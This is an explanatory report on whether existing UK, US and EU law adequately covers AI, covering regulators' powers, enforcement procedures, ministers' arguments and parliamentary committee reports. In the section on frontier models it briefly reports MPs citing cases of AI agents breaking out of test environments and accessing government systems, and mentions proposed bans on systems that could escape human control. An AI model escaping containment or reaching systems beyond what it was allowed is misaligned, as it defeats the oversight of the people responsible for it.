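# When governments say existing law already covers AI: what regulators did afterwards

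## What the claim means and how existing law is enforced

Governments that decline to pass a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) tend to take the existing-law position. They say a general law is unnecessary because laws on safety, consumer protection, discrimination and personal data already apply to AI, and existing regulators can deal with it adequately by enforcing those laws.

The UK is the clearest example. It has no dedicated AI law, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*. A white paper of March 2023 listed five non-binding principles, including fairness and safety, and left each regulator to decide how to apply them in its sector. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept this arrangement. It has discussed a narrower law for the most powerful models but has not published one. In the US, the heads of four federal bodies took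 a similar position in 2023. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote, "Existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". The EU, by contrast, passed a statute written specifically for AI, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. But enforcement against AI in the EU still rests mostly on data protection, consumer and competition law, according to the Europe-wide chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

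Critics of the existing-law position disagree about the remedy. Some think the law has gaps that only legislators can fill, while others think the law is adequate but regulators lack the staff and money to apply it.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Existing law covers AI" can mean that a law applies to AI, that someone can enforce that law, or that someone does enforce it. People who make the claim often shift between these meanings, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A lawyer can often tell whether a law applies by reading it. Whether a regulator can enforce it depends on what the regulator may lawfully demand and order, and on whether it employs people who understand the system. Whether a regulator does enforce it can be checked by looking at which firms received which orders and what came of them.

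A parliamentary hearing in February 2026 shows how easily a regulator's ability to enforce the law can be confused with its enforcement record. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, told members that his office had the powers it needed. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said her problem was "less about powers" than capacity. Both were talking about the ability to enforce, and neither answer indicates how many AI cases the two bodies had brought.

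### How a law from 1974 can apply to AI

The existing-law position leans on technology-neutral law, meaning law that regulates conduct or outcomes whatever tool someone uses.

Workplace safety is the oldest of the usual examples. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them, so it applies "regardless of the technology being used", according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for Great Britain. A warehouse that brings in AI-steered forklifts must assess the risk of a collision and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, as it would with human drivers. The warehouse is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on or for other people. The company that built the steering software is the developer, and it has duties too. The government confirmed that section 6 of the Act extends to AI software in the *Question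 to the Department for Work and Pensions* on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. Section 6 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure it is safe. It prescribes no particular test, so the supplier devises its own.

Consumer law works in much the same way. If a shop's chatbot tells customers that they cannot return faulty goods, the shop is as responsible as if a sales assistant had said it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, told businesses this in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), and added that they remain responsible even when another company supplied the AI.

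Equality law forbids indirect discrimination, which means using a neutral rule or tool that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The nearest equivalent in US law is called disparate impact. For example, if an employer's CV-ranking program marks down long career breaks, it may discriminate against women, who take more of these breaks to raise children, even if the program is not given applicants' sex.

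The UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, governs data protection. It covers any handling of personal data, from the training of a model to the app on someone's phone. A bank that feeds customers' records into an AI credit-scoring model must tell them how it uses their data and, if the risks to them are high, assess those risks beforehand. Malcolm described this law to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as "technology neutral", though he admitted that parts of it are awkward to apply. For instance, people have a right to have their data deleted, but it cannot simply be deleted from a trained model, so regulators have to decide what filters or blocks would do instead. A firm may therefore know that the law applies without knowing what it must do to comply.

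Another limit of neutral wording is that it covers AI only where the law already dealt with the harm. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told the same hearing that Parliament had chosen to leave most legal but harmful content outside the Online Safety Act 2023, except where it harms children. Misinformation that breaks no law therefore stays outside the Act, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

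### Who enforces which law

The table lists the main regulators that governments name when they say existing law already covers AI. It also lists the authorities under the EU AI Act for comparison.

| Body | Law it enforces | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| HSE (UK) | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Prosecution: unlimited fine, or up to two years in prison for an individual |
| CMA (UK) | Consumer law, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Fine of up to 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater |
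| EHRC (Great Britain) | Equality Act 2010 | Notice requiring an action plan, which a court can enforce; no power to fine |
| Information Commission, formerly ICO (UK) | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater; court order to restrict access |
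| Federal Trade Commission, FTC (US) | FTC Act, against unfair or deceptive practices | Order to destroy algorithms; civil penalties for breaching an order |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | Federal consumer finance laws | Civil penalties that can exceed $1 million a day for knowing breaches |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (US) | Federal job discrimination laws | Lawsuit for back pay and damages |
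| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division (US) | Federal civil rights laws, including the Fair Housing Act | Lawsuit for court orders, damages and civil penalties |
| National data protection authorities (EU) | GDPR | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater; ban on processing |
| National consumer authorities (EU) | EU and national consumer law | Fines, with maximums that vary by country |
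| National market surveillance authorities (EU) | AI Act | Fine of up to 7% of global turnover |

The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The ICO therefore produced most of the UK data protection record up to December 2026. Several sector regulators also have AI in their remit, including those for medicines and medical devices, financial services and energy. CMS points out that no single UK body is in charge of AI, and that regulators may differ in how or when they enforce.

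The sanctions are uneven. A company that misleads its customers through a chatbot risks a fine of up to a tenth of its worldwide turnover, but the equality regulator cannot fine the same company if its hiring software discriminates against women.

### From complaint to appeal

The CMA's procedure is a good example to go through step by step, because the CMA (2025) has published a plain summary of it for businesses under investigation. The other UK regulators follow a similar procedure.

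A case starts with a complaint, an inspection, a press report or the regulator's own research. HSE inspectors visit workplaces, and employers must report serious injuries to them. The CMA needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a case, and it then normally publishes a page that names the business. Under the *Equality Act 2006*, the EHRC must also suspect an unlawful act before it may investigate.

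The regulator's next step is to demand information. The CMA can send an information notice at any time, even without an open case, and can fine a business that ignores the notice or gives false answers. This step matters a great deal for AI because the evidence is often inside a system that only its developer can examine. The ICO had long been able to demand documents, and at the February hearing Malcolm described forthcoming powers to compel witnesses and to make a firm pay for a technical report on its own system.

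If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator makes a provisional finding. The CMA calls this a provisional infringement notice and may issue one when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a firm broke the law, a higher standard than suspicion. The notice contains the evidence and any proposed fine, and the firm can reply in writing or at a hearing. The ICO's draft *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025) describes the data protection equivalents, the preliminary enforcement notice and the notice of intent. The EHRC must send its draft report to the accused organisation and give it at least 28 days to respond.

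A regulator takes formal action only when it is satisfied that a breach took place. CMS's *Judge, Jury and Executioner*, a briefing on the CMA's rules, lists the three tests from lowest to highest: having grounds to suspect a breach, having grounds to believe there was one, and being satisfied that there was one. Once satisfied, the CMA can fine the firm and direct it to change its conduct or compensate customers. The EHRC's equivalent is an unlawful act notice, which can require an action plan. If the organisation ignores the plan, the EHRC can ask a court within five years to order compliance, and breaking that order is an offence.

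The organisation can then appeal. It has 60 days to challenge a CMA decision in the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, and six weeks to challenge an EHRC notice in a tribunal or county court. Appeals in data protection cases go to a tribunal, according to *DPA 2018*, an online summary of the Data Protection Act.

Many cases don't go through this whole process. The CMA can drop a case because it has other priorities, without deciding whether anyone broke the law. It can accept undertakings, which are promises to put things right, in which case the firm pays no penalty and admits nothing. In a settlement, the firm admits the breach, gives up its right to appeal and gets up to 40% off the fine. The EHRC can make an agreement with an organisation that it thinks has broken the law, also without an admission.

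### Lawsuits, and rules that apply before a product is sold

A person harmed by an AI system may be able to sue without a regulator's help. The *Equality Act 2006* leaves individuals free to bring their own discrimination claims whatever the EHRC does. A regulator chooses which cases to bring on the public's behalf, and its fines normally go to the state, although the CMA can also order compensation. Someone who sues has to gather the evidence and find the money, but keeps any damages. In the US the two routes overlap, because a worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main job discrimination statute.

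Money is the usual obstacle to suing. Stephenson told the hearing that a food courier locked out of his work by facial recognition software could not have afforded to sue without the EHRC's support. The EHRC has a statutory power to give such help, including legal representation.

Both routes are after-the-fact enforcement, meaning that someone acts only once a product is in use and a breach is suspected. Under the alternative, prior approval, nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator or authorised body has cleared it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without their own regulator. She asked the witnesses whether any of them could refuse approval to a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that firms must consult his office about some high-risk uses of data, but that it had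 "no veto as such". Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom has no such power either.

Prior approval requires the developer to show that a product is acceptable, while after-the-fact enforcement requires the regulator to find grounds for suspicion first. A short list of enforcement cases may therefore mean that few firms broke the law or that few people noticed. Defenders of the UK's approach argue that prior approval would slow down useful products, and the 2023 white paper rejected an AI Act for Britain partly for that reason.

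The distinction between enforcing existing law after the fact and checking AI systems in advance is not sharp. Some medical devices already need outside clearance in the UK, with or without AI, and the EHRC can ask a court to stop discrimination that it thinks is likely to happen. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most of the uses it lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer carries out the assessment itself and does not need prior approval. The Act's high-risk duties have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

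### What counts as enforcement

To test whether regulators enforce the law, this report from here on counts formal actions but not guidance. A formal action is a step with legal effect on a named organisation, such as an enforcement notice, order, fine, settlement, recall or court claim. Undertakings and agreements count if the regulator can enforce them. Research, speeches and sandboxes (supervised trials in which firms try out products with a regulator's advice) do not. A demand for information requires a firm to reply but doesn't determine whether it broke the law, so it counts only if the regulator punishes someone for ignoring it. Each case counts once, even if it produces a notice, a fine and an appeal. Private lawsuits, including those that a regulator helps to fund, belong in a separate tally.

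Under this rule, the 2023 US statement does not count. In it, Chopra and colleagues pledged to use their powers vigorously, but a note at the foot of the document describes it as unenforceable and without direct legal effect. The earlier FTC orders they mention do count, since they made firms destroy algorithms trained on data the firms should not have collected.

The rule can exclude changes that may protect more people than a small fine would. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data after the ICO looked into them. Those changes count only if a notice or a binding promise lay behind them. Malcolm told the February hearing that early work with developers was among the most effective things his office does, and he may be right. But outsiders can rarely check what a firm would have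 done anyway, whereas an order has a date, a named recipient and a stated breach.

### AI-harm cases and AI-claims cases

Formal actions that mention AI come in two kinds, and they are evidence for different things.

In an AI-harm case, the way an AI system worked or was used caused the alleged breach. For example, a letting agency might score applicants with software trained on past evictions. The software gives low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom belong to one ethnic minority, and the equality regulator takes the agency to court. To win, the regulator has to find out what the software did and whom it affected.

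In an AI-claims case, a firm misled people about what its AI product could do. For example, a company might sell schools a program to catch exam cheats and advertise it as 99% accurate, although nobody has tested it. The consumer regulator would fine the company for the advertisement. It would need to know very little about AI, and would treat an untested claim about a vitamin pill the same way. If a school then failed honest pupils because of the program, that would be a separate AI-harm case, probably against the school.

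Cases about companies' claims for their AI products are real enforcement, and they benefit buyers. But a regulator could bring dozens of them without ever examining a model, so they are weak evidence that regulators can handle an opaque system that injures someone or rejects them for a job.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Any total will be approximate and will probably understate AI harm, because some cases end in private. Title VII bars the EEOC from publishing what the parties say in conciliation, when it tries to settle a charge out of court, unless they consent in writing. Individuals who sue also often settle on confidential terms.

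Other cases are public, but their records don't mention AI. Regulators file cases by the law that was broken, so an accident report may describe a forklift and a crushed foot without mentioning the software that steered the vehicle. Many other cases never begin because the people affected don't know AI was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI played a part in a decision about them. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her won't know to complain about it.

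This problem barely affects AI-claims cases, because the word "AI" is in the advertisement. They are easy to find, so they will make up a larger share of any list than of actual breaches. A generous count can also include cases that involve no AI, because journalists and firms apply the label "AI" to quite simple software and the 2023 US statement covered "automated systems" in general.

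## The case that existing law is enough

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's white paper of March 2023, gives the fullest case for relying on existing law. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation." She thought a hasty law would burden businesses, and the government wanted more evidence about the risks before deciding whether to legislate.

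The main argument, set out in a section titled "Regulating the use – not the technology", is that rules should depend on how AI is used. For example, an online clothes shop that uses a chatbot to sort customer queries is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a hospital that uses similar software to help diagnose patients could do serious harm. A single rule for chatbots would be too strict for the shop or too lenient for the hospital. The government also reasoned that risk varies within a sector, since software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even in critical infrastructure. A regulator who looks at a particular use can also consider what would be lost by not using AI for it.

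Existing regulators would therefore use the powers they already had to apply the five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The public would gain no new rights. The government rejected a new AI regulator because one would probably conflict with the existing regulators. It expected to pass a short law later requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the law was unnecessary. Lord Harper, who had been a minister in that government, was still asking for such a law in a June 2026 Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

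The government acknowledged that existing law had gaps. It wrote that nobody yet knew whether consumer law would properly protect people who buy products with AI inside them. It also conceded that road safety law, which works by licensing human drivers, could not deal with self-driving cars. It said Parliament could pass narrow laws to fix such gaps as they came up.

### How Labour took over the policy

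In February 2024 ministers asked 13 regulators, including the HSE, CMA, EHRC, ICO and Ofcom, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the white paper consultation, told them to cover the AI risks in their sector, the steps they were taking, whether they had the skills they needed, and their plans for the next 12 months. All 13 had replied by 1 May, according to the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024). The plans are not formal actions, but they are a baseline for checking what the regulators did later.

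The government also conceded in its 2024 response that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once people understood the risks better, and it argued for binding duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its position was that existing law was enough for now and for most uses.

Labour came to power that July and promised binding rules for those same companies. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, complained in the June 2026 debate that his own government had dropped the promise. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, endorsed the previous government's policy on other uses of AI and told Parliament in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to *AI regulation in the UK*, a review by the law firm Bird & Bird.

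Lawyers at Bird & Bird noted, though, that the Conservatives had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while Labour's action plan encouraged them to promote innovation. The government's letters to regulators seem to show the same shift. In 2024 ministers asked regulators to analyse risks. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators and, according to Lloyd, asked how they would enable safe AI-powered innovation.

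### AI and linear regression

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the argument most boldly on 25 February 2026, at a later session of the inquiry that had heard from Malcolm and Stephenson. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that on liability "there is no difference whether a technology is AI technology, linear regression technology" or another statistical method (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Linear regression is a two-hundred-year-old way of fitting a straight line to data, for example to predict a flat's rent from its floor area.

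A lender that turns down applicants because of their ethnicity breaks the Equality Act whether a neural network, a regression formula or a clerk made the decision. The Act therefore has a practical advantage over a dedicated AI law, which has to define AI and which a firm can try to escape by arguing that its software falls outside the definition.

Lord Murray of Blidworth raised a case that showed the limits of the argument. In 2024 it emerged that an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag possible benefit fraud had produced discriminatory outcomes. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or a linear regression. On his own argument that hardly matters, because the department had the same equality duty either way. But Lord Murray's point was that campaign groups had brought the problem to the government's attention. Even when the same liability applies to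 two tools, a breach can be harder to notice with one than with the other.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, told Narayan that AI might not be radically new as a technology but its impacts were. He agreed, and said he worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped the people trying to stop them.

Ministers grew more cautious later in the year, mainly about the most advanced systems. In September, a government spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always ..." (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. In October, the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test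 their products (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

By December the case against a general law had also changed. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He still pointed to sector regulators, but added that Britain depends on American systems and that stricter rules could make them harder to get (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). The concern about access is a reason to avoid new law even if existing law is inadequate, so evidence about enforcement cannot settle that argument.

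### "No AI exemption" as a warning and as an argument

The best-known American version of the position comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in April 2023, in the FTC's press release about the joint statement from four federal bodies. The departments of education, health, homeland security, housing and labour joined a wider version of the statement in April 2024.

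Khan meant it as a warning, and went on to promise vigorous enforcement. The rules on credit make the warning stronger. A US lender that refuses someone credit has to tell them why, and Chopra and colleagues cited guidance that a lender cannot excuse a breach by saying its technology is too complex, opaque or new. If a lender's model cannot produce a reason, the lender has a legal problem, and the regulator does not need to work out what happened inside the model. Existing law can therefore sometimes deal with opacity by requiring the firm to explain its decisions.

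In the joint statement, the signatories set out which laws applied and what they would do with them. They did not claim that existing law was adequate, and they could have supported new legislation without contradicting the statement. All four had left or lost their posts by February 2025, and a later section covers what happened to their pledge.

Politicians have also used this idea to oppose new laws. In March 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill that would have put duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. One of his reasons was that laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already placed responsibilities on them. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban exempted generally applicable laws, which treat AI like anything else, so its supporters could argue that ordinary legal protections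 would survive. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump went further in December 2025, using existing law as a possible ground for setting aside newer state laws. He ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers.

The difference between the two uses affects how to judge the evidence. Khan could bring cases, so anyone could check later whether she had acted on her warning. A governor who vetoes a bill because other laws apply relies on other people to enforce them, some in agencies he does not control.

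### The European argument about products

In the EU the dispute has mostly been about physical products. Makers of surgical robots and industrial presses had to meet EU safety law long before the AI Act, and for many products an outside body has to check that they comply. Manufacturers and some member states argued that extra AI duties would make firms prove the same thing twice.

EU legislators accepted this argument for some products. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, and the EU is supposed to work them into its transport rules instead. The Act applied alongside sector law to machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, although a manufacturer could cover both in one assessment.

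People made the argument again in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. Medical device makers wanted the same treatment as car makers, and the Commission proposed this in December in a separate revision of the medical device rules. Defenders of sector law could also point to the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, an ordinary product law that addresses an AI risk by requiring outside assessment of certain safety components that keep learning after they leave the factory.

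The existing-law position is probably strongest here, because these sectors already have technical standards, specialist inspectors and, in many cases, prior approval. It does not extend far beyond them, since no product regulator inspects, for example, a program that ranks job applicants before an employer starts using it.

### The premise that harms matter more than tools

The British, American and European versions of this argument share four premises, each of which could turn out to be wrong: harms matter more than the tools that cause them; sector regulators know the context in which AI is used; general AI statutes go out of date quickly and duplicate existing duties; and legislators can fill gaps one at a time.

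The claim that harms matter more than tools is most convincing where liability depends on results. If a landlord's software rejects one ethnic group far more often than others, a regulator already has much of its case, however the software works. Cases that regulators won without examining the model would support the claim.

The white paper gives a good reason to doubt that existing law is enough. It defines AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy. An adaptive system learns patterns from data, so people may be unable to explain its results. An autonomous system can act without a person's continuing control, so it may be hard to say who is responsible. The government chose these features because it thought they created the need for a "bespoke regulatory response", even though the paper proposes to regulate uses of AI and not the technology. If complaints about AI decisions keep failing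 because nobody can show what the system did or who controlled it, while similar complaints about human decisions succeed, then it would matter whether a decision was made with AI.

### The premise that sector regulators know the context

Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, defended this premise at a House of Lords hearing, transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He argued that a large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, poses different risks when used to write poetry than when used to recommend medical treatment. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association, added that regulators know the rules in their own field and are well placed to see where there are gaps.

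The best evidence that existing law is enough would be cases where regulators found AI problems in their own sectors before campaigners or journalists did. The case of the benefit fraud algorithm is evidence against that claim.

The premise would also be weaker if regulators in different sectors kept meeting the same problem and solving it separately. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, listed the issues that AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias and automated decisions, and said in the June 2026 debate that they were exactly the same elsewhere. He wanted one set of principles, preferably with one regulator. Lloyd, replying to a similar point, said that regulators have different goals, so consistency is not always the most important thing. An energy regulator, for instance, has to think about decarbonisation.

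Both may be right, since a common principle can need different applications. The harder problem is a flaw introduced when a developer trains a model, because it can reach every sector that uses the model. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the 2023 hearing that very few regulators had the powers to look that far up the supply chain. He saw many advantages in regulating AI close to its use, but only if regulators had enough resources and together covered every area that AI affects. His institute's research indicated that Britain did not meet those conditions.

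### The premise that general statutes date quickly and duplicate duties

The history of the EU AI Act lends some support to the claim that AI-specific laws become outdated quickly. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They amended the Act within two years of its coming into force. But much of that amendment postponed duties, which is better evidence that people weren't ready than that the rules were obsolete.

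Older kinds of law also go out of date. The Online Safety Act became law about a year after ChatGPT's release, but it covers chatbots only if they search the live internet, let users interact with each other or fall under its rules on pornography. By February 2026 Narayan was asking Parliament for powers to bring other chatbots under the Act. A fair test of the premise would compare how often governments amend AI statutes with how often they amend other laws to keep up with AI.

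Lloyd said that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating the existing ones. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer, argued that more red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over small new ones.

Businesses had complained to the government about duplication under existing law. The white paper describes an imaginary insurer that delays a new pricing system because it cannot work out what data protection, equality, consumer and financial rules require. A comparison of what similar firms spend on compliance under the British arrangement and under the EU Act would be useful evidence. In June 2026, Baroness Uddin asked whether the government had done a cost-benefit analysis of its approach, and Lloyd did not mention one in her reply.

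### The premise that legislators can patch gaps one at a time

The government cites the chatbot gap as an example of a successful fix, since ministers identified the gap and asked for a power to close it. They also created a specific criminal liability for developers whose models can generate child sexual abuse material. These measures are narrow, so Parliament can pass them without first agreeing on how to define AI.

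How well this works depends on how quickly someone finds each gap and how much damage happens in the meantime. Narayan said the testimony of bereaved parents had helped prompt the search for gaps in online safety law, although their children's deaths involved other online services, not chatbots. He also told Onwurah that he had not seen a single review of gaps across all uses of AI. The premise would be stronger if a working remedy soon followed the first reports of a harm, and weaker if nobody was responsible for finding a gap or the harm was too large to undo.

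The government's answer to the danger of irreversible harm is its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, some of them before release. Lloyd said it had tested more than 30, and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. But the institute has no statutory basis and relies on companies to give it access.

Even if all four premises hold, existing law is enough only if someone enforces it. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether protections remained robust after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had loosened the limits on automated decisions, Narayan replied that the main safeguards were still there, but that "a huge amount of this remains a question of enforcement quality".

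## The case that existing law leaves gaps

Narayan spoke as if the duties were in place and only their enforcement was in doubt. The committee he was addressing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, came to disagree. In its report of 14 September 2026, it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Two months later a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The European Commission had also decided that new law was needed, although it accepted that existing law applied to AI.

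These critics describe four kinds of gap. Sometimes no rule applies to the company best placed to prevent a harm, such as the developer of a general-purpose model. Sometimes nobody can detect a breach, or people suspect one but cannot prove it. Sometimes nobody has the power to stop a harm in time. A new law would help more with some of these problems than with others.

### The human rights committee's report

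The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law was sufficient to protect human rights in the context of AI. It held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Its main complaint was that the UK laws that could apply to AI mostly take effect when someone puts a system to use, so responsibility falls on deployers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee thought large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to customers with less money and less ability to spot a fault.

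A small housing charity might build its advice service on a large company's language model. If the model gives worse advice to people who write in broken English, the charity may be liable for discrimination, even though only the developer can retrain the model.

The committee also objected that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that people have few effective ways to challenge decisions made with AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 59 numbered findings in the report, 20 of them recommendations.

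The AI Bill that the committee wants would grade systems by risk. A party-planning tool would face light duties, while a system that posed a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable care to prevent harm, according to their role. Organisations would have to tell people when they use AI in ways that significantly affect them, and for what purpose. The bill would ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban the development of very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm, for instance by escaping human control. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and punish breaches.

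Committee members thought the EU AI Act might be a useful starting point for some of these duties, but they did not present it as a proven model. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said no country's current approach to AI was fit for purpose. The government missed its deadline for replying to the report, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

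### Ten gaps in the rules for the most advanced models

Another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, looked mainly at frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Developers can refuse it access, and they don't have to tell it about incidents or act when its assessment of a model's safety differs from their own. The MPs mentioned recent cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

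Their ten gaps can be sorted into the same four kinds:

| Kind of gap | What the MPs found missing or inadequate |
|---|---|
| No rule applies | Definitions of acceptable harms and risks; controls on training, containment and use of models inside the company |
| Nobody can find out | Statutory powers to get access to models; mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Nobody can prove it | Independent verification of safety claims; safety evidence before release; rules on liability and redress |
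| Nobody can act in time | Powers to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that cannot be undone |

The MPs did not think one statute would close all ten gaps. They proposed targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. They also asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

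Their report is weaker evidence against the existing-law position than it may seem, because the government had already conceded in 2024 that developers of the most capable models might need binding duties. The human rights committee's report is a more direct challenge because it concerns the everyday uses of AI, such as managing workers, that ministers say existing law can deal with.

### The European Commission's reasoning

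The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020, three years before the British government's white paper, and started from much the same premise. EU laws on consumer protection, data protection and discrimination were "in principle fully applicable" to AI, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *European Commission publishes White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. But the Commission thought a lack of transparency could make breaches hard to identify and prove, so the law might need to change even where it already applied.

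The European Commission named four features of AI: opacity, complexity, unpredictability and autonomous behaviour. The App Association, a trade group, noted that the Commission expected these to cause trouble for enforcers and for people seeking compensation. The British government later gave similar reasons, adaptivity and autonomy, why AI needed a special response. It disagreed with the Commission mainly about whether existing regulators could provide one.

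According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, the Commission saw no need to rewrite liability rules completely but wanted to ensure that victims of AI would not find it harder to get compensation than victims of traditional products. This comparison is a useful test for any alleged gap, because many legal claims are difficult whether or not they involve AI.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The accompanying *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* argued that some AI systems could create new risks to safety and fundamental rights, and could also make existing risks more likely or more severe. The second argument holds even if existing law already covers every harm. A legislator might accept that discrimination law applies to a hiring tool and still want extra safeguards, because one tool can reject far more people than one manager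 can.

### When no rule applies to the developer

Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". He said very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI, except in fields such as medicine where safety law already requires them. Several important areas, including recruitment and the administration of benefits, have no regulator of their own.

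At the February 2026 hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Breeze of Ofcom could not immediately think of a harm that no regulator covered, since data protection and equality law apply across the economy. Existing law does reach developers, contrary to the simplest version of the gap argument, because data protection law covers model training and workplace safety law puts duties on some suppliers.

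It applies to them only for particular harms, though. A company may train a model on lawfully obtained data and sell it to a bank, which finds that the model gives women lower credit scores. The bank is responsible for the discrimination, while the developer may have broken no rule. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about how to regulate foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Breeze said Ofcom had no powers over the models themselves.

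The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, made the strongest reply to the gap argument. In July 2026 it concluded that the law of England and Wales could largely deal with AI-related harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Victims could rely on contract, negligence, product liability or defamation law. The statement covers claims between private parties, so it does not address the complaint that regulators lack powers.

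The UKJT also thought that careless users, and developers of tools for a narrow purpose, were more likely to be liable than the developers of foundation models. The law firm Freshfields explained that foundation model developers would usually be less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A defender of existing law would find this sensible, since a steelmaker isn't responsible for every injury caused by a knife. The human rights committee would see it as the gap in the law. Who is right depends on whether developers can foresee and prevent such harms more cheaply than their customers can, which probably varies from one harm to another.

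Experts had told Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, then a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, that AI supply chains had too many layers to allocate responsibility. She doubted this. The owners of a car company may know nothing about engineering, she said, but people still look to whoever profits from the car. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the committee in December 2025 that businesses are left to negotiate the contracts between them. A large developer can therefore use its contracts to shift the cost of a failure on to a small customer.

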